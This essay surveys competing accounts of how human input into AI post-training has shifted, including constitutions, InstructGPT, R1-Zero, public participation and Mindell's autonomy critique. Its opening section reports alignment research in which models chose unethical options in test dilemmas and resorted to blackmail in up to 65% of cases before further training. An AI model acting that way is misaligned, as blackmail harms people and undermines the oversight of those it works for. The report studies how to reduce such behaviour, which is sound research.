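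The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar temptations and trained Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted them. Then they tried giving the model three sentences of instructions (77 words) while it wrote those answers, telling it to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instructions before training the new model, so it learned only from the answers, which now tended to include ethical reasoning.

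In a third approach, the user had the dilemma and Claude gave advice. The user might want help with a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule. Claude drafted an answer and rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Answers that resist similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
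| The same kind of answers, written with the 77 words of instructions | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those answers | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a set of temptations 28 times larger, even though the advice looked much less like the tests. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. When the researchers left out the final rewriting step, the model took the bad option 19% of the time, so most of the benefit came from checking the answers against the constitution.

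Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. They suspected that models in unfamiliar situations were falling back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

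Models wrote nearly all this training text, so a count of human-written examples would be close to zero. But people wrote most of the constitution that shaped the text, tried many versions of the data and decided what the tests should measure. The idea that human work was relocated rather than removed explains this well. However, the study lacks a comparison with a different constitution. A model might improve just as much if another model had written the principles, provided that they were clear and came with reasons. That experiment would show whether it matters that people wrote the document.

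### Fewer authors, more influence

About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT. The constitution lists five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. This change can be described as less human input if one counts hours, or as more concentrated input if one counts influence.

Influence can be measured roughly with a formula that economists use for market concentration. If person $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the input, the effective number of contributors is

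$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Forty contractors who each supply an equal share have an effective number of 40. In an invented example where one author writes 60% of a document and four others write 10% each, the effective number is 2.5. The model could change a great deal without the main author but would barely change without one of the contractors.

Both descriptions can therefore be true, since the people who write a constitution may spend fewer hours than a large group of labellers and still have more influence per hour than any labeller had. Mowshowitz gives an example of what a few editors can change. In its October revision of the Spec, OpenAI retired the style guidance, including instructions to love humanity and to be curious. He objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The effect on the models is unclear, since OpenAI admits they do not yet fully follow the Spec,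 but no single annotator could have made such a change.

But InstructGPT's 40 contractors applied the researchers' instructions, so some of the authority was already concentrated with the researchers, though the number of labellers made this harder to see. A published constitution makes it easier to see who decided and to object. OpenAI's process is somewhat broader, since dozens of people have written text for the Model Spec and anyone at the company can propose changes, but they all work for OpenAI.

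The relocation account is weakest where models now help do the work that human judgment was supposed to have moved to. Claude models helped write Claude's constitution, language models write rubrics, and Anthropic has begun to automate the research that repairs its models' behaviour. If people keep handing each new job to models soon after taking it up, relocation starts to look like slower removal.

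### Accumulation: why old methods stay

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton criticised histories of technology that concentrate on when things were invented and neglect how long people used them. The German army, for example, still depended on horses in the Second World War, long after the lorry was invented. Lambert's account of post-training, in which the methods complement one another, is similar in spirit.

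All eleven of the recipes that Lambert and Timbers collected still include supervised fine-tuning, which is good evidence for this view. *Teaching Claude Why* adds an explanation of why developers add new methods. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat-based RLHF, which had worked well enough while people mainly used models to chat but left gaps once models began to use tools and act by themselves. Anthropic responded by adding documents, better examples and more varied reinforcement learning, and the benefits were cumulative. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training".

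OpenAI likewise says that no single method can teach everything in the Spec. Following instructions, staying within safety limits and expressing the right amount of doubt often require different techniques. A developer who wants a model to calculate 735, explain a ferritin result and admit when it is unsure therefore has reasons to keep three methods.

However, a method can keep its name while people supply less of what goes into it, as when Claude wrote the demonstrations for *Teaching Claude Why*. The removal narrative includes this change, which accumulation leaves out. Accumulation also doesn't easily explain DeepSeek's decision to drop conventional reward models for tasks without an automatic check, since developers sometimes abandon a method when a cheaper one will do.

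### Alternation: a chart with a dip in it

Silver and Sutton, the best-known advocates of learning without human data, describe three eras in their essay. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero learned from games with precise rewards. In the era of human data that followed, researchers "largely discarded" learning from experience in favour of models trained on human text and preferences. The era of experience is now beginning. Starting from 2017, human input in their history rises sharply before it falls, rather than declining steadily.

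Backgammon programs moved from human examples to self-play before Go programs did. In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro trained a program called Neurogammon on expert play, and a few years later his TD-Gammon learned mainly by playing against itself. In 2016 AlphaGo learned from human games, as Neurogammon had, and a year later AlphaGo Zero learned without them.

The chart in the essay is weaker evidence than this history. Silver and Sutton call the chart a sketch, and its vertical axis only "suggests" how much of the field's effort and computing went into reinforcement learning. The amount of reinforcement learning is also a poor measure of how little people contribute. InstructGPT and AlphaZero both used it, but InstructGPT learned from hundreds of thousands of human comparisons, while AlphaZero used none. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a million answers written by another model uses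 no reinforcement learning and needs hardly any new human labels.

The pendulum comparison also implies a full return to learning from experience, which language models have not made. R1-Zero and AlphaProof both started from networks trained on large amounts of human writing, so they kept the largest human contribution even as they moved back towards learning from experience. Silver and Sutton treat the era of human data as a useful detour on the way to something better, not as half of an endless cycle. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is testing whether AI can learn from experience without starting from human writing.

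### Participation: more people with a say

The other accounts measure how much or where people contribute. Supporters of participation care more about who contributes and whether their contributions change anything.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike and favoured statements that every group supported. Leaving aside a correction for small numbers of votes, it scored a statement $s$ by multiplying the share who agreed in each group $g$:

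$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_g p_g(s)$$

Suppose 90% of a large group and 20% of a small one support the principle that a model should reassure worried patients. If the large group is 70% of the public, 69% of people agree overall, but the consensus score, which multiplies the two groups' rates of support, is only 0.18. A principle supported by 85% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.68. The method therefore protects a minority from principles it dislikes.

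The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. These encouraging results suggest that asking the public need not make a model worse.

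Its influence on Anthropic's products was much smaller. In 2024 the company added one of the project's principles, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The scoring method can also leave a model without guidance on questions that divide people. If the ten doctors who split six to four over reassurance formed two groups, the principle would score zero and be dropped.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) preserves disagreements between raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk with 21 language models. The dataset links about 8,000 conversations and their ratings to the individual participants. People from different backgrounds tended to raise different subjects and prefer different models, so changing the raters may change which model is rated highest.

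*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to handle such differences. Applied to the doctors, they look like this:

- The model can present the range of reasonable views, and tell the patient that low iron is usually treatable but that she still needs the follow-up tests.
- It can adapt to the person, by finding out how worried she is before it chooses a tone.
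- It can match the population, and give the reassuring answer six times out of ten.

The last approach is better suited to a model that simulates a survey than to one that advises a patient. Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that standard alignment training, even though it uses human feedback, can make a model's answers less representative of the range of human opinion.

Later work helps to explain why. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. A rater's choice between two nearly alike answers reveals little about what she wanted, so the researchers had models write deliberately different answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them.

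Companies have continued to consult the public. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some parts where they did not. The company is now asking where people disagree with the new version, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a much larger exercise, in which 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries described what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers are useful, but describing one's hopes gives a person less control than voting on a principle.

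Participation is the weakest of the four accounts as a history of what developers have done. By Willison's count, the acknowledgements of Claude's constitution list fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. People outside the company had some influence, but no random sample of a thousand members of the public wrote or voted on the document. Participation also doesn't explain why models became so good at mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on a vote.

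### Mindell and the myth of steady autonomy

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), the historian and engineer David Mindell criticised three beliefs about robotics that together closely resemble the removal narrative: that machines advance in a line from human control through remote control to full autonomy, that they replace people one job at a time, and that a fully autonomous machine works without people at all. He argued that human, remote and autonomous systems had developed together, and that even an autonomous machine carries out its designers' intentions.

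Mindell's examples come from fields where people had strong reasons to automate. The Apollo spacecraft had a computer capable of landing on the Moon, yet on all six landings the commander helped control the final descent. Airlines can use automatic landing in fog, but some adopted displays that help pilots land the aircraft themselves. He also noticed that robots often gained links to people as they moved from the laboratory to real work, because the people paying for an underwater survey wanted to know what the vehicle was finding and to redirect it.

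DeepSeek followed this last pattern when it put some human input back for the released R1. Mindell's advice to ask where the people are and what they are doing is also useful for reading claims about "zero data".

The comparison has limits. Owners pay to supervise an underwater vehicle because it can be lost. A failed attempt at a sum costs almost nothing, so training can safely run for days without anyone reading the answers. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples and needed no human help during a game. Mindell studied machines at work in unpredictable places, so his argument applies better to tasks such as explaining a blood test than to problems with a fixed answer.

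Driverless taxis have also advanced further since 2015 than Mindell's scepticism about fully autonomous cars would suggest. Their operators still employ staff who give the cars remote guidance when the software cannot handle a situation. This supports his claim that the people do not vanish, but one person can now assist many cars, so each journey requires less human work.

### Is solving a problem the same as understanding it?

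In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, proposed a different way to judge progress. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major open problems but object to treating this as the goal, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of understanding, since people usually needed new ideas to do it, and other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them.

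There are 14 multiples of 7 below 100, and their sum is 7 × (1 + 2 + … + 14). Pairing 1 with 14, 2 with 13 and so on gives seven pairs that each add up to 15. The pairs total 105, and 7 × 105 is 735. A pupil who understands this method can add up the multiples of any number. A program that checks for 735 gives the same reward to that pupil, to one who adds the numbers one by one, and to one who remembers the answer.

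By this measure, a proof found without human help is unfinished until people understand it. The medallists write that AI's ideas need "willing mathematicians" to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. In their account, the important human contribution comes after the training and the proof, so neither the removal narrative nor a count of labels would include it.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures when Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) appeared a week later. One response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks a "village of mathematicians"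 may have to interpret what AI produces, as has happened with some human proofs.

Nguyen's example weakens the idea that understanding has to fit in one person's head. It doesn't address the medallists' worry about speed, because people took decades to write those thousands of pages, and others could learn along the way. The medallists' measure also has a practical weakness, since insights are harder to count than solved problems. That may be part of why companies prefer to count problems.

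### Five readings of one sequence

The table applies all five accounts to the same methods, with the fact that gives each the most trouble in the last row.

| Method | Removal narrative | Relocation | Accumulation | Alternation | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's self-play (2017) | Human games go | People choose the game and design the system | Self-play, already in use, now works alone | Swing to simulation | No change |
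| InstructGPT's demonstrations and comparisons (2022) | People write less and rank more | Judgment sits with labellers and their instructions | Two steps join pretraining | Swing to human data | About 40 contractors apply the researchers' rules |
| Constitutional AI's principles (2022) | A model replaces many labellers | Judgment moves into principles | Model comparisons join human ones | Still mostly human data, some of it secondhand | Fewer people judge, but the rules are readable |
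| R1-Zero's automatic checks (2025) | Human-written reasoning goes | Effort moves to problems and answers | Checks join, and R1 restores examples | Swing back towards experience | No change |
| Rubrics and long specifications (2025–26) | Fewer human decisions for each answer | Experts and a few authors set standards | Written standards join the rest | Human standards mixed with model-made data | Many people consulted, few decide |
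| Hardest fact to explain | Human input rose between 2017 and 2022 | Models now help write the standards | DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models | Human text stayed throughout | Company staff still control the final documents |

The accounts differ on who will write the rubric for the ferritin question in a few years' time. If the removal narrative is right, a model will write it and no doctor will need to read it. If relocation is right, doctors will have moved on to writing something more general, perhaps a statement of what patients are owed. If accumulation is right, doctors will still be writing some rubrics, alongside whatever comes next. If alternation is right, demand for doctors' own examples will return after automatic methods run into trouble. Supporters of participation would want patients involved as well.
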